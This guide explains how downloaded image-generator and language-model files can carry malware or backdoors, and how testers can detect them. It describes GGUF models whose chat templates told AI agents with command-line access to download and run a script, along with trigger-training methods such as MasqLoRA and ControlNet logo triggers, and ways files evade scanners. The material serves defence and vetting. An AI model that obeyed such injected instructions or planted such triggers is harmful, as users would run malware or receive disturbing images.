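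The security company Trail of Bits writes in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download models from public sources have "little to no protection" against malicious files. The company makes a competing tool, and its claim was probably too harsh even then, since Hugging Face's scanners do catch known malware. But the record of misses supports its main point, that a clean scan isn't a good enough reason to open a pickle file on a computer that matters.

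### Malware in GGUF language models

Malware can also enter through a format that doesn't use pickle, as it did in the five malicious repositories mentioned earlier. The security-research group malspark found them on 26 November 2026 by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that they had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the number of users was probably lower. According to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, Hugging Face had taken all five down by 29 November, when the count was 2,807.

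All five were language models in GGUF, a format for running such models on a personal computer. A GGUF file starts with a header and a table of settings, followed by the weights. One of the settings is the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives and can add text the user never sees. Programs that load the file read only the positions listed in the header, so they ignore extra data after the last array of weights and report no error.

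An account named Mir2k used both features in two models. It appended a Windows program to the end of each file. The program could steal passwords and control the computer. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account changed them so that the models began every answer with a command. A user who ran the command in a terminal would unpack and start the program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading the models did not start the program, and that anyone who had downloaded them before 26 November had the program but not the command that activated it.

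The other three models came from an account named timdedid and had no hidden program. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This is a backdoor in the ordinary sense, with a common phrase as its trigger, but the attacker put it in a readable template instead of the weights. malspark could therefore find it by scanning 572,184 templates with a program, whereas a text search would not find a trigger phrase stored in weights.

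According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the five. Pickle scanners had nothing to detect, because GGUF files contain no pickle instructions. One of the hidden programs was too far from the end of the file for a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes, and compression had removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for from the other. The rate of five in 3.27 million is a minimum, because the scan looked only for poisoned templates and hidden data. It would have missed other malware and any backdoor in a model's weights.

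Image generators also circulate as GGUF files, mostly compressed versions of large models such as FLUX.1-dev, which could carry hidden data at the end in the same way. A denoising network doesn't hold conversations, so an attacker would need another way to get the user to start the program. Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar checks for hidden data without running the model and can rebuild the file with the same weights. Safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end, but language models in that format keep their chat templates in a separate file, so a poisoned template can come with them too.

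### Two adapters that pass the same scan

Suppose a studio has two LoRA adapters for drawing harbours. Both are valid safetensors files with the same array names, shapes and number type. To simplify the arithmetic, let each word be a vector of three numbers: "inkharbour" is (1, 0, 0), "sportswear" is (0, 1, 0) and "boat" is (0, 0, 1). Each adapter has a 2×3 matrix A and a 2×2 matrix B, and adds BA times the word's vector to what the generator would otherwise compute for that word.

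| | First adapter | Second adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (0.9, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.9, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0) |
| Rows of B | (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, −0.3) | (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, −0.3) |
| Added for "inkharbour" | (0.18, 0.45) | (0.18, 0.45) |
| Added for "boat" | (0.24, −0.12) | (0, 0) |
| Added for "sportswear" | (0, 0) | (0.24, −0.12) |
| Malicious code | None | None |

The first adapter changes harbours and boats, as its page advertises. The second also responds to "sportswear", which the page doesn't mention. The two files have the same size and header, and they hold the same ten numbers with only the 0.4 in a different column, so the average and largest value also match. Every scanner described above would give both files the same correct result, because neither contains code.

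The difference is harder to see in a real adapter. Stable Diffusion 1.5 spreads a word's meaning across 768 numbers, so no column of A belongs to "sportswear". An adapter may react to some direction among those numbers, but which words point that way depends on the text encoder, and what the reaction looks like depends on the denoising network. The adapter contains neither. The same change could add a brand's logo or a harmless fabric pattern.

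A backdoored file and its clean counterpart would have different hashes, but this doesn't help someone without a trusted copy. Two clean training runs on the same pictures also produce files with different hashes if they start from different random seeds. A hub could use the hash to block exact copies of a reported file, but not a copy with one weight slightly changed.

The array names in the header usually show which parts of the generator an adapter changes, so a user can notice that an adapter for a drawing style also alters the text encoder. But honest adapters commonly do this too, and Chen and colleagues built a working attack that changes only the cross-attention matrices. A user can therefore use the names to decide where to look, but not to show that a file is safe.

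### The order of steps

The user should start with the steps that need no judgement, which are to accept only formats that hold data and no code, and to take only the files the generator needs. For image models, the safe format is nearly always safetensors. If the file is a GGUF, the user should also check for hidden data after the weights.

The user should then scan the file, wait for every result, and treat an error or a missing badge as a failure. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends scanning a model before loading it, then running it for the first time in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to passwords, sensitive data or working systems. This makes sense for safetensors files too, because the program that loads them can have flaws.

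Some files, including many older embeddings, are available only in a pickle-based format. Converting one to safetensors requires loading it, so any hidden code would run during the conversion. The user should convert the file on a disposable virtual machine with no network connection or saved passwords, with PyTorch's restricted mode on. They should copy only the new safetensors file off the machine, then delete the machine and the original.

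The last step is to record the SHA-256 hash of the file the generator will load, and of the original if the user converted it. Programs should fetch the recorded version rather than the repository's current one. Someone who had pinned Mir2k's first version would not have received the changed template. If the user saves the model at lower precision, any behavioural test should use that copy, because rounding changes the weights. Researchers have built language models whose planted behaviour appears only after rounding.

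## How personalization methods hide a trigger in a file

In the example of the two harbour adapters, a person picked the numbers that made one of them respond to "sportswear". A real attacker doesn't have to, because ordinary training tools can compute suitable numbers from pictures the attacker chooses.

Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that personalization methods can hide a trigger in a file. They ran two standard methods, textual inversion and DreamBooth, with default settings, and changed only which pictures went with which caption. AAAI, a large AI conference, published their paper in 2024.

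To teach an image generator to draw their own dog, a user trains it on a few photographs of the dog captioned "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a rare string with no meaning of its own. If the photographs show a pink backpack instead, the model learns to draw the backpack for "[V] dog", because the training loss doesn't measure whether a caption fits its picture.

BadT2I, an earlier attack that Zhai and colleagues published in 2023, needed hundreds of caption-picture pairs and long training, and it could tie a trigger only to a broad category such as "dog". Huang and colleagues used four to six pictures and one graphics card to tie a trigger to one particular dog. This precision matters most when the target is a person. In one demonstration, the phrase "young people" produced the face of Donald Trump. Huang and colleagues argue that a picture of a recognisable politician can cause trouble that a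 picture of an unspecified person would not.

### Triggers that are new words

Textual inversion adds a new phrase to the text encoder's dictionary and trains only that phrase's embedding vector.

The new entry can be an invented string or a phrase made of ordinary words. Once "beautiful car" is in the dictionary, the tokenizer treats the two words as a single token whenever they are adjacent, and that token's vector makes the model generate the attacker's dog. "Beautiful" and "car" keep their old entries, so either word alone still produces normal pictures. Huang and colleagues showed the same effect with other phrases. "Beautiful teapot" produced a particular vase while "teapot" produced a teapot, and "small nice cat" produced a toy duck while "small cat" produced a cat.

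Across two trigger phrases, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", and 15 kinds of target object, the attack success rate ranged from 93% to 100% and averaged 99.3%.

A trigger made of one invented string is easier to notice than a two-word trigger. When Huang and colleagues trained "[V]" alone on pictures of a certain can, the prompt "[V] car" produced cars with a texture like the can's. Two-word triggers didn't have this effect.

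Huang and colleagues suggest looking for this kind of backdoor in the dictionary, but expect this to be difficult because a defender doesn't know which of tens of thousands of entries are new. That seems too pessimistic for a checkpoint that builds on a well-known model. The original dictionary is public, so a program can compare the two and list any additions. It should also compare the vectors, in case an attacker has changed an existing entry. A legitimate checkpoint may have additions too, but a person can read a short list, and "beautiful car" would look odd on it. A trigger is even harder to hide in a separate embedding file, because the generator must be given the word that calls up the vector.

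### Triggers made of existing words

DreamBooth trains the denoising network to respond in a new way to a prompt the model can already process. It adds no entries to the tokenizer's dictionary, because the tokenizer splits "[V]" into "[", "V" and "]", which are already there. The text encoder doesn't change.

The network knows what a car looks like, so "[V] car" leads it to draw cars in general, but the mismatched pictures train it to draw one particular dog for the same prompt. According to Huang and colleagues, this conflict is why the poisoned network sometimes draws the dog and sometimes a car.

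How often a DreamBooth backdoor produces its target depends heavily on the trigger phrase. For "[V] car", success ranged from 44% to 100% over the same 15 targets and averaged 85%. For "[V] fridge", it ranged from 89% to 100% and averaged 99%, almost as good as textual inversion. The usual description of DreamBooth backdoors as unreliable therefore fits "[V] car" but hardly fits "[V] fridge".

The stronger objection to DreamBooth as an attack is that it damages the model. When Huang and colleagues trained it on "beautiful car", both "beautiful" and "car" changed their meaning. In the test that produced the spoiled backpack pictures described earlier, between 6% and 43% of the poisoned models' images across seven everyday objects passed as the object requested, compared with 94% to 100% for the clean model.

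The team also varied how many of the six training pictures showed the target, which was always the dog in this test. The rest were normal pictures of a car or a fridge, generated by the clean model.

| Method and trigger | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, "[V] car" | 1% | 75% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | 2% | 49% | 77% | 99% | 100% |
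| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 2% | 0% | 3% | 15% | 77% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 1% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures help in judging whether an uploader planted a backdoor on purpose. In such a small training set, one picture with the wrong caption does almost nothing, and at least half the pictures have to be miscaptioned in the same way before the trigger works. An uploader who captioned one picture carelessly is therefore unlikely to have made a reliable backdoor by accident. A consistent error could still create one, for instance if a captioning program gave the same wrong label to every picture of one object.

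### Why a poisoned LoRA adapter can fail

A LoRA adapter is more like DreamBooth than textual inversion because it changes weights and adds no words. Old and new meanings should therefore compete in it as they do in DreamBooth, and one careful test showed this competition.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, wanted an adapter that does what its page advertises and also reacts to a natural phrase. They first tried the obvious approach, training a standard adapter on two sets of pictures mixed together. Car pictures captioned "car" taught it the advertised function, and pictures of a different object, such as a cat, captioned "cool car" served as the poison. The trigger worked in 5.4% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL, a larger model in the same family.

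An example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose each phrase's text vector has two numbers, with "car" at (1, 0) and "cool car" at (1, 0.1). The adapter multiplies the first number by a weight w₁ and the second by w₂, then adds the result to the generator's response. To keep "car" producing a car and make "cool car" produce a cat, it should add 0 for "car" and 1 for "cool car". Only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10 achieve this exactly.

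Training has trouble reaching those weights. It changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so each "cool car" picture pushes w₁ ten times as hard as w₂. Each "car" picture pushes w₁ back towards 0. With equal numbers of both, w₁ stays near 0.5 for a long time, and both phrases move about halfway towards a cat. A real adapter has millions of weights, but it has the same problem because the two phrases lie so close together that whatever it learns for one, it mostly learns for the other. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, the adapter kept its honest function and went on drawing cars.

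Lyu and colleagues blame the small size of the adapter. They compare a low-rank update to a filter that lets through smooth changes and blocks sharp ones, such as a different picture for almost the same phrase. The DreamBooth results suggest that this is at most part of the cause. DreamBooth changes the full denoising network, with no limit on rank, and "[V] car" still failed in many images, so the similarity of the phrases seems to matter whatever the size of the update.

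The 5.4% that Lyu and colleagues found comes from one demanding case, in which the trigger phrase contains the word that the adapter advertises, so it doesn't show that simple attacks on adapters generally fail. To test a detector, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, trained 840 backdoored adapters with several published methods and checked that the adapters worked. One of the methods was the older VillanDiffusion, which puts a text trigger at the end of a normal prompt and changes only the denoising network. Chen and colleagues' secret-string attack avoids the training problem because it writes the backdoor directly into the weights of a finished adapter.

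### How MasqLoRA moves the trigger onto the target

The solution that Lyu and colleagues found, which they call MasqLoRA (short for Masquerade-LoRA), changes the problem. They no longer ask the denoising network to draw a cat for something that looks like a car prompt. They change the text encoder so that "cool car" arrives at the denoising network looking like "cat". In symbols, the goal is

T′("cool car") ≈ T("cat"),

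where T is the original text encoder and T′ is the encoder with the adapter loaded. In the small example, "cool car" would move from (1, 0.1) to somewhere near the vector for "cat", say (0, 1), while "car" stayed at (1, 0). The denoising network has always known how to draw a cat from a cat's vector, so it has very little to learn.

Lyu and colleagues move the trigger's vector by training with a contrastive loss, which falls as the vector gets closer to the target ("cat") and further from the trigger's ordinary meaning ("car"). The loss measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

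This is easier than the first approach, probably because "cool" enters the text encoder as its own token, with a vector quite unlike that of "car". The encoder can react to that token before the two phrases blend into similar codes. The method also gives the poisoned pictures extra weight in the early denoising steps, which determine an image's rough layout. According to Lyu and colleagues, the extra weight mostly improves the quality of the triggered pictures.

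An attacker has to keep the contrastive loss moderate to keep the trigger hidden. When Lyu and colleagues made it too strong, prompts for a plain "car" began to produce cats as well, which anyone using the adapter would come across.

Programs can load an adapter's changes to the denoising network and the text encoder separately. MasqLoRA depends on the text-encoder changes to redirect the trigger, so loading only the denoising-network changes should remove much of the backdoor. This is an inference from the attack's design and is untested in the published work. The precaution would also weaken harmless adapters that train the text encoder, and it would not stop attacks that leave the text encoder unchanged, as some of Chen and colleagues' do.

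### What MasqLoRA achieved

For the object test, Lyu and colleagues used "cool car" as the trigger and a cat, a dog and a plane as targets. They generated 5,000 triggered and 5,000 ordinary images for each target. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each triggered image showed the target. The attack success rate was 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

The test used many images, but every triggered image came from the same prompt, "a photo of a cool car", with different random noise. Users often type long prompts with descriptive phrases, and the earlier results on phishing links and gore show that the words around a trigger can change its success rate by a factor of three or more. So 99.8% is a good estimate for that prompt but a less reliable one for the phrase in general.

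The side effects were small. Compared with a clean adapter for the same subject, MasqLoRA had an FID of 15.97 and an LPIPS of 0.118. The poisoned adapter that failed scored 15.54 and 0.117, so image quality barely distinguishes an adapter whose trigger nearly always works from one whose trigger almost never does. On ordinary prompts, MasqLoRA's CLIP score was 31.42, about 3% below the clean adapter's 32.36. The adapter has 28 million weights, which take up about 56 megabytes at two bytes per weight, well within the usual range for image adapters.

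Each adapter in the style test was advertised for one of six art styles, such as ink and wash or pixel art. The trigger was the phrase "high-quality" in front of the style's name. The targets were six categories of disturbing content: nudity, violence, horror, gore, deformity and self-harm. The success rate ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% across the 36 combinations of style and category. Averages were similar across styles (80% to 83%) and across categories (79% to 83%).

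This test is more worrying than you would expect from its lower numbers, because many people add its trigger, "high-quality", to prompts by habit. An adapter like this would show disturbing pictures to users who had done nothing unusual. If it were popular, complaints would expose it within days of its release. An attacker who wanted the backdoor to last would have to choose a rarer phrase and accept fewer victims.

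The true rates may also be somewhat higher than the published ones. Chen and colleagues' automatic judge missed about 14% of sexual images. If Gemini missed the same share, the average of 83% for nudity would correspond to a true rate of about 96%. This is a rough estimate, since the two studies used different judges and images.

Lyu and colleagues also loaded up to four MasqLoRA adapters at once.

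| Adapters loaded | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, object triggers | 99.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| CLIP score on ordinary prompts, objects | 31.22 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 27.3 |
| Success, style triggers | 81.4% | 77.2% | 68.7% | 65.5% |
| CLIP score on ordinary prompts, styles | 30.6 | 27.3 | 25.9 | 23.4 |

The object triggers still work well when adapters are combined. The style adapters interfere with one another, and with four combined, ordinary pictures match their prompts much less closely, which a user would probably notice. All the adapters in this test were backdoored, so the table doesn't cover the typical case, in which a user combines one backdoored adapter with several clean ones.

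### How far other teams' results agree

Two other teams have worked with MasqLoRA. One of them, Liu and Zhang, used it to train 240 adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 30 source concepts and six trigger words. Half the adapters had object targets and half had style targets. They report that the adapters worked, so the attack doesn't depend on cars or the phrase "cool car".

Lyu and colleagues also noticed that, across several kinds of attack, most fragments of a trigger and most words close to it in meaning or spelling could set off the backdoor too. If the trigger is "fashion", for example, "fashionable" may also get a strong response. This is to be expected of an adapter, which reacts to a direction among the text vectors and so to any word near that direction. A trigger made by textual inversion works only when the tokenizer finds the exact phrase, because the new vector isn't used otherwise.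 A tester may therefore be able to expose a backdoored adapter without guessing its exact trigger. Lyu and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden fall in similarity between pairs such as "car" and "cool car".

The other comparison comes from *LoRango* (2026), which describes a backdoor that needs two adapters at once. It tested MasqLoRA as a baseline on SDXL, where MasqLoRA scored 90.3% from 3,000 images with the same judge, compared with the original 99.6%. The table compares published figures for several attacks, including EvilEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly.

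| Attack | Huang and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues, SD 1.5 | Lyu and colleagues, SDXL | *LoRango*, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 69.4% | 75.2% | – | 54.1% |
| Personalization (Huang and colleagues) | 99.3% | 82.5% | – | 89.6% |
| EvilEdit | – | 98.3% | – | 73.2% |
| MasqLoRA | – | 99.8% | 99.6% | 90.3% |

Each team's method scores highest in its own tests, and in *LoRango* the new method reaches 98.7% on SDXL. This can happen without cheating, because a team knows how to tune its own attack and usually runs the others with their published settings. The tests also differ in triggers, targets and base models, and *LoRango* warns that its baselines use different kinds of trigger.

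The gap for personalization seems to exist because Lyu and colleagues ran the DreamBooth version of the attack, while the 99.3% is for textual inversion. They list 860 million changed weights for the attack, which is the size of the whole denoising network. Their 82.5% is also close to the 85% that DreamBooth averaged for "[V] car" in Huang and colleagues' own tests. The gap is therefore probably not a failure to replicate the result.

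MasqLoRA did much worse on newer models. In *LoRango*'s tests, it succeeded in 20% of images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the FLUX generator, compared with 90% on SDXL. Each figure comes from only 20 images, so the true rate behind the 20% could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, but the drop from SDXL is too large to be chance. A likely reason is that the attack relies on the text encoder, and the newer models process prompts differently. It's also possible that the attack needs adjusting for each model and nobody has done so. These results are weak evidence that newer models are safe, since the two-adapter attack reached 95% and 80% on the same two models.

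### A trigger in a control image

Some attacks need no trigger words. ControlNet is an add-on network that lets a user steer a generator with a picture, such as an outline drawing or depth map, so that the result follows its shapes. The base model's weights stay frozen, and the ControlNet adds its own corrections at every denoising step. People share ControlNets the way they share adapters. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, count more than 1,100 of them on Hugging Face.

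Lapid and Dubin, who work at the security company DeepKeep, planted a backdoor in a ControlNet's training data. They added a logo to one corner of each picture in a small share of the training set. They then made new outline drawings from the altered pictures and paired them with an explicit image of the attacker's choice. They did not change the loss or the training program. The ControlNet learned to follow normal outlines and to produce the explicit image when the outline contained the logo.

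The experiments used 1,000 training pictures from ImageNet (photographs of objects) and 1,000 from CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits). Poisoning 1% of either set means poisoning ten pictures. An image counted as a success if a classifier rated it explicit and it resembled the attacker's picture.

| Pictures and base model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
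| Objects, Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Lapid and Dubin found that with 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of four settings, exactly 90% in a third, and 64% in the fourth. Their conclusion that 1% is enough for more than 90% success is therefore too broad. Adding more poisoned data didn't consistently raise the success rate. For faces on Stable Diffusion 2, it fell from 98% to 74% and then rose to 92%, which looks like chance variation between training runs. In every setting, though, ten poisoned pictures were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than half the time.

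The evidence for stealth is weaker. Lapid and Dubin write that ordinary images from a poisoned ControlNet look the same as those from a clean one, but their quality table covers only ControlNets with 1%, 5% or 10% poisoned data. Without figures for a clean ControlNet, readers can't tell from the table whether poisoning changed image quality.

The weight matters most when checking a ControlNet for a backdoor. Users can adjust it to change how strongly the ControlNet influences the image, much as they can with an adapter. The backdoor almost never appeared below a weight of 0.4, but above 0.5 it quickly became reliable in three of the four settings. A tester who uses a low weight would see nothing wrong, so tests should also run at full weight. Testing prompts won't help, because the trigger is in the picture. The logo can be too faint to notice in a photograph but clear in the outline drawing,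 so a service that accepts users' pictures should examine the drawing too.

Lapid and Dubin assume an attacker who can only slip images into someone else's training data. A dishonest uploader has an easier job, since they control all the data and can retrain until the trigger works. But ordinary users seem unlikely to activate such a trigger, because they would have to supply a control image containing the logo. A service that lets strangers upload control images is a more likely victim, because an attacker could upload one with the logo in it.

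### Owners who plant backdoors on purpose

Huang and colleagues point out that a company could also use this mechanism defensively, by planting a trigger in its own model so that a secret phrase produces the company's logo. If a competitor later passed the model off as its own, the company could type the phrase and show the result.

*THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) uses backdoors to stop people from misusing a shared concept. Its example is a textual-inversion embedding of a building. Anyone who downloads the embedding can generate the building in any scene, including on fire, and spread the picture as news. The creator can't prevent this by adding a filter, because the downloader runs the generator on their own computer and can remove the filter.

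Wu and colleagues therefore put the restriction into the embedding. While training the vector, the creator supplies a list of forbidden words such as "on fire" or "naked". One part of the loss trains the vector to produce the building in normal prompts, and the other trains it to produce an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot, when the prompt contains a forbidden word. The finished file looks and loads like any other embedding.

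A single vector contains no instructions, but it can react to other words because the text encoder mixes the tokens of a prompt, which makes the code for each token depend on its neighbours. Training searches for a vector that produces the building when mixed with "painting" or "photo" and a teapot when mixed with "fire".

A vector can hold only a limited number of such conditions. Wu and colleagues group words of similar meaning and give each group one substitute picture, so "flames" can trigger the protection even if the list contains only related words. A long list also slows training. With ten forbidden words, the direct method took about 5.5 times as long as normal training, so they use a faster approximation that samples some of the words at each step.

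The tests covered four kinds of misuse (deception, sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content) on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the original latent diffusion model. A hundred people who did not know what the study was about judged whether the images matched the forbidden prompts. With the protected embeddings, 95% to 100% of the images failed to match, as intended, compared with 2% to 47% with normal embeddings. The 47% was for sexual material on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which seems to have been poor at such images anyway. The protection also worked in 99% to 100% of cases wherever the forbidden word appeared in the sentence, even in ungrammatical prompts.

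The effect on honest users was small. On normal prompts, the generated images usually resembled the subject slightly less. The largest fall in the CLIP-based similarity score was from 0.85 to 0.80, and the score rose in two of the eight combinations of misuse and model. The images followed the rest of the prompt about as well as before.

Wu and colleagues assume that the person misusing the embedding can't train their own. This may be true for a private person's face or a new product, because few pictures exist. The assumption is weak for a famous building, since anyone with a handful of photographs can make an unprotected embedding with the standard tools. The protection is most useful when the embedding's creator holds the only good pictures of the subject.

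Huang and colleagues' trigger is the embedding's own name, which a careful user can read. Wu and colleagues' embedding keeps its advertised name and is triggered by other words in the prompt, so someone vetting the file can't find the trigger by reading the name. The method does not restrict the substitute picture to a teapot, or the list of trigger words to ones a well-meaning creator would forbid. An attacker could choose an ordinary word as the trigger and an offensive picture as the substitute, and the file would still hold only a small set of numbers.

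A hidden condition doesn't prove bad intent. Someone who types "a photo of the tower on fire" and gets a red teapot may have triggered a protection that works as its creator intended. The model's page should mention such a restriction. If it doesn't, it is better to ask the uploader before reporting the file to the hub.

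## Testing a single file for hidden behaviour

A file can have a known uploader, a recorded hash and a clean scan and still draw something its page doesn't mention, so finding hidden behaviour means testing what the file does. Some tests need only an ordinary image-generating program and patience, while others need a short script. The scripted tests usually take less machine time. Generating a few hundred images can take a fast graphics card most of an hour, but a script can measure in seconds how an adapter reacts to every word in the text encoder's vocabulary.

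### Ordinary prompts, with and without the file

The simplest test checks whether the file makes images more explicit. The tester writes a few hundred neutral prompts, such as "a woman reading on a train", and generates an image from each one twice, once with the base model alone and once with the file loaded. Both runs use the same seed and settings, so any difference comes from the file.

Many of the prompts should involve people, since a drift towards nudity can't show in pictures without them. Half should contain the file's activation word and half should omit it, because some hidden behaviours depend on it and others work better without it. None should mention children. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate sexual images of children is unlawful in the United States and other jurisdictions, whatever the intent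 and even if the attempt fails.

An automatic classifier can sort the images, but a person should check a random sample of those it passes, since automatic judges miss some explicit images. The test then compares the pairs in which only one image is explicit. Suppose that in 300 pairs, 20 are explicit only with the file and 2 only without it. If the file made no difference, each of those 22 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 8,000 tests, so the result is strong evidence that the file makes explicit images more likely.

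If a file labelled as ordinary produces explicit images, the cause is seldom a backdoor and more likely a careless or evasive uploader. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the adult-content labels on hubs as noisy because uploaders supply them, and report that many adapters labelled as ordinary specialize in explicit images, though they don't say how many. The user can reject the file without knowing the cause.

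A checkpoint is harder to test this way because the tester can't unload it. The closest substitute is to compare it with the original model of the same family. The two models' pictures will differ in many ways, so only the overall rate of explicit images is worth comparing.

The test can find a dormant trigger only by luck. Every style adapter that Lyu and colleagues poisoned would have passed it with three hundred neutral prompts that didn't include the words "high-quality".

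### Changing the words around the advertised concept

Lyu and colleagues speculate that attackers will prefer common words to obscure symbols, and suggest concentrating on the vocabulary around the adapter's main concept. The studio with the ink-drawing adapter would keep "harbour" and "inkharbour" fixed and change the words beside them, as in "a misty harbour", "a detailed harbour" and "a high-quality harbour". The tester should start with words that people add by habit, and also try some of them at the end of the prompt, where one published attack puts its trigger.

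Suppose the studio generates 300 images and none is explicit. If the true rate of explicit images were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The studio can therefore be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for prompts like the ones it sampled. A trigger it hasn't tried could still produce explicit images every time.

Now suppose the trigger is one of 2,000 common adjectives and produces its target 80% of the time. If each of the 300 images used a different adjective, the chance that the trigger was included is 300/2,000, or 15%, and the chance that it was included and fired is 0.15 × 0.8, or 12%. The studio would miss the backdoor 88% of the time. This is consistent with the 1% bound, because a trigger that appears in one prompt in 2,000 raises the average rate by only 0.04 percentage points.

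Testing every adjective is practical. In an older test reported in Tom's Hardware's *Stable Diffusion Benchmarks*, an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card, generated 13.4 images a minute with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

| What the studio generates | Time on one card | Chance of seeing the target |
|---|---|---|
| 300 adjectives, one image each | 22 minutes | 12% |
| 2,000 adjectives, one image each | 2.5 hours | 80% |
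| 2,000 adjectives, two images each | 5 hours | 96% |
| 2,000 adjectives, three images each | 7.5 hours | 99.2% |

At the smaller size of 768 × 768 pixels, the same card is more than twice as fast, so one image for each adjective would take less than an hour and a quarter. The studio would have to repeat the work for each file and each base model, and a person or program would have to check the images.

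Detection is more likely if words close to the trigger also set off the backdoor, as they usually did in Liu and Zhang's adapters. If six of the 2,000 adjectives set it off 80% of the time, testing 300 images would have about a 54% chance of revealing the backdoor.

Longer triggers make the search impractical. Testing all four million ordered pairs of 2,000 adjectives would take about 207 days on the same card, and testing every eight-letter string would take about 30,000 years.

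These figures assume that a tester recognises the target on sight. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how often a tester who knows what to look for can find it by generating images and checking them. They trained adapters on photographs of 50 celebrities and used a captioning program to write prompts from other photographs of each person. For each check, they generated ten images and ran a face classifier on them. This found 6% of the celebrities that the models had learned, and 66% in a test with cartoon characters.

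Methods that search for an effective prompt did better but took longer. One found 92% of the celebrities, but only 55% of its positive results were correct, and each check took about 33 minutes. Plain captions probably did poorly because they left out names, since a caption such as "a woman in a red dress" is unlikely to make the model draw one particular woman. Activating a hidden trigger by describing the picture it produces is at least as hard.

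### When one picture looks wrong

A single image that doesn't match its prompt, such as a cat in place of a car, is weak evidence of a backdoor because image generators often make such mistakes. A backdoor differs from these ordinary errors in producing the same mismatch repeatedly.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, turned this into a procedure that needs no access to the weights. Suppose the prompt is "a cool car beside a lighthouse" and the picture shows a cat beside a lighthouse, with a tree behind. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model (one that can describe pictures) lists those in the image several times over. The program keeps the objects that appear in at least half of the lists. It then sorts them:

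- The lighthouse is in both the prompt and the picture, so it is probably unrelated to any trigger.
- The cat and the tree are only in the picture.
- The car is only in the prompt.

The program deletes some of the matching objects from the prompt, leaving "a cool car", and generates a new batch of images. For each suspicious object, the vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it contains a cat, and the program averages the probability of "yes". For a missing object, it averages the probability of "no". The tree will probably disappear from most of the new images, but if the cat stays in nearly all of them, the program reports a backdoor. Similar checks cover added logos and changes of style.

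Li and colleagues first tried a simpler comparison, the CLIP similarity between each prompt and its picture. It clearly separated triggered images only when the attack replaced the whole picture. When the attack swapped one object or changed a style, most of the image still fitted the prompt, so the scores overlapped with those of normal images. UFID, an older detector, looks for suspiciously similar pictures across altered prompts. It failed on object swaps because the rest of the picture varied as much as in normal images.

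The procedure tests a prompt, so it can't find a backdoor until someone has typed the trigger. It is useful after a prompt has produced something unexpected, such as a cat. Once the cat appears consistently, the tester can delete the remaining words in the prompt one at a time to learn which of them produces it.

### Comparing phrase pairs in the text encoder

MasqLoRA redirects its trigger inside the text encoder, which leaves a trace that a tester can measure without generating images, a slow process. Lyu and colleagues propose looking for this trace with a method they call systematic semantic probing. The tester lists phrase pairs such as "car" and "cool car", computes the cosine similarity of each pair in the base model, loads the adapter, recomputes the similarities and looks for pairs whose similarity has dropped sharply.

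In the earlier example with two numbers per phrase, "car" at (1, 0) and "cool car" at (1, 0.1) have a similarity of 0.995 in the base model. A benign adapter might shift "cool car" to (1, 0.2), lowering the similarity to 0.98. MasqLoRA would move it to about (0, 1), lowering the similarity to about 0. Lyu and colleagues call the first change a slight "semantic drift" and the second a "cliff-like drop".

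The evidence for the method is thin. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the trigger word "cool", the similarity fell sharply for the backdoored adapter and stayed close to the base model's for a clean one. Lyu and colleagues propose no threshold and give no false-alarm rate. They tested the method only on their own attack, MasqLoRA, whose training loss pushes the trigger away from its ordinary meaning. The probe measures that same change, so it was almost certain to succeed.

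The comparison would miss a trigger that isn't on the tester's list, whether it is a secret string or a common word. It would also miss attacks that change only the denoising network, because the text encoder then gives exactly the same similarities before and after loading, however harmful the adapter is. Lyu and colleagues also saw the collapse inside the denoising network, so a tester can repeat the comparison there, but nobody has reported how well this works for attacks that don't change the encoder.

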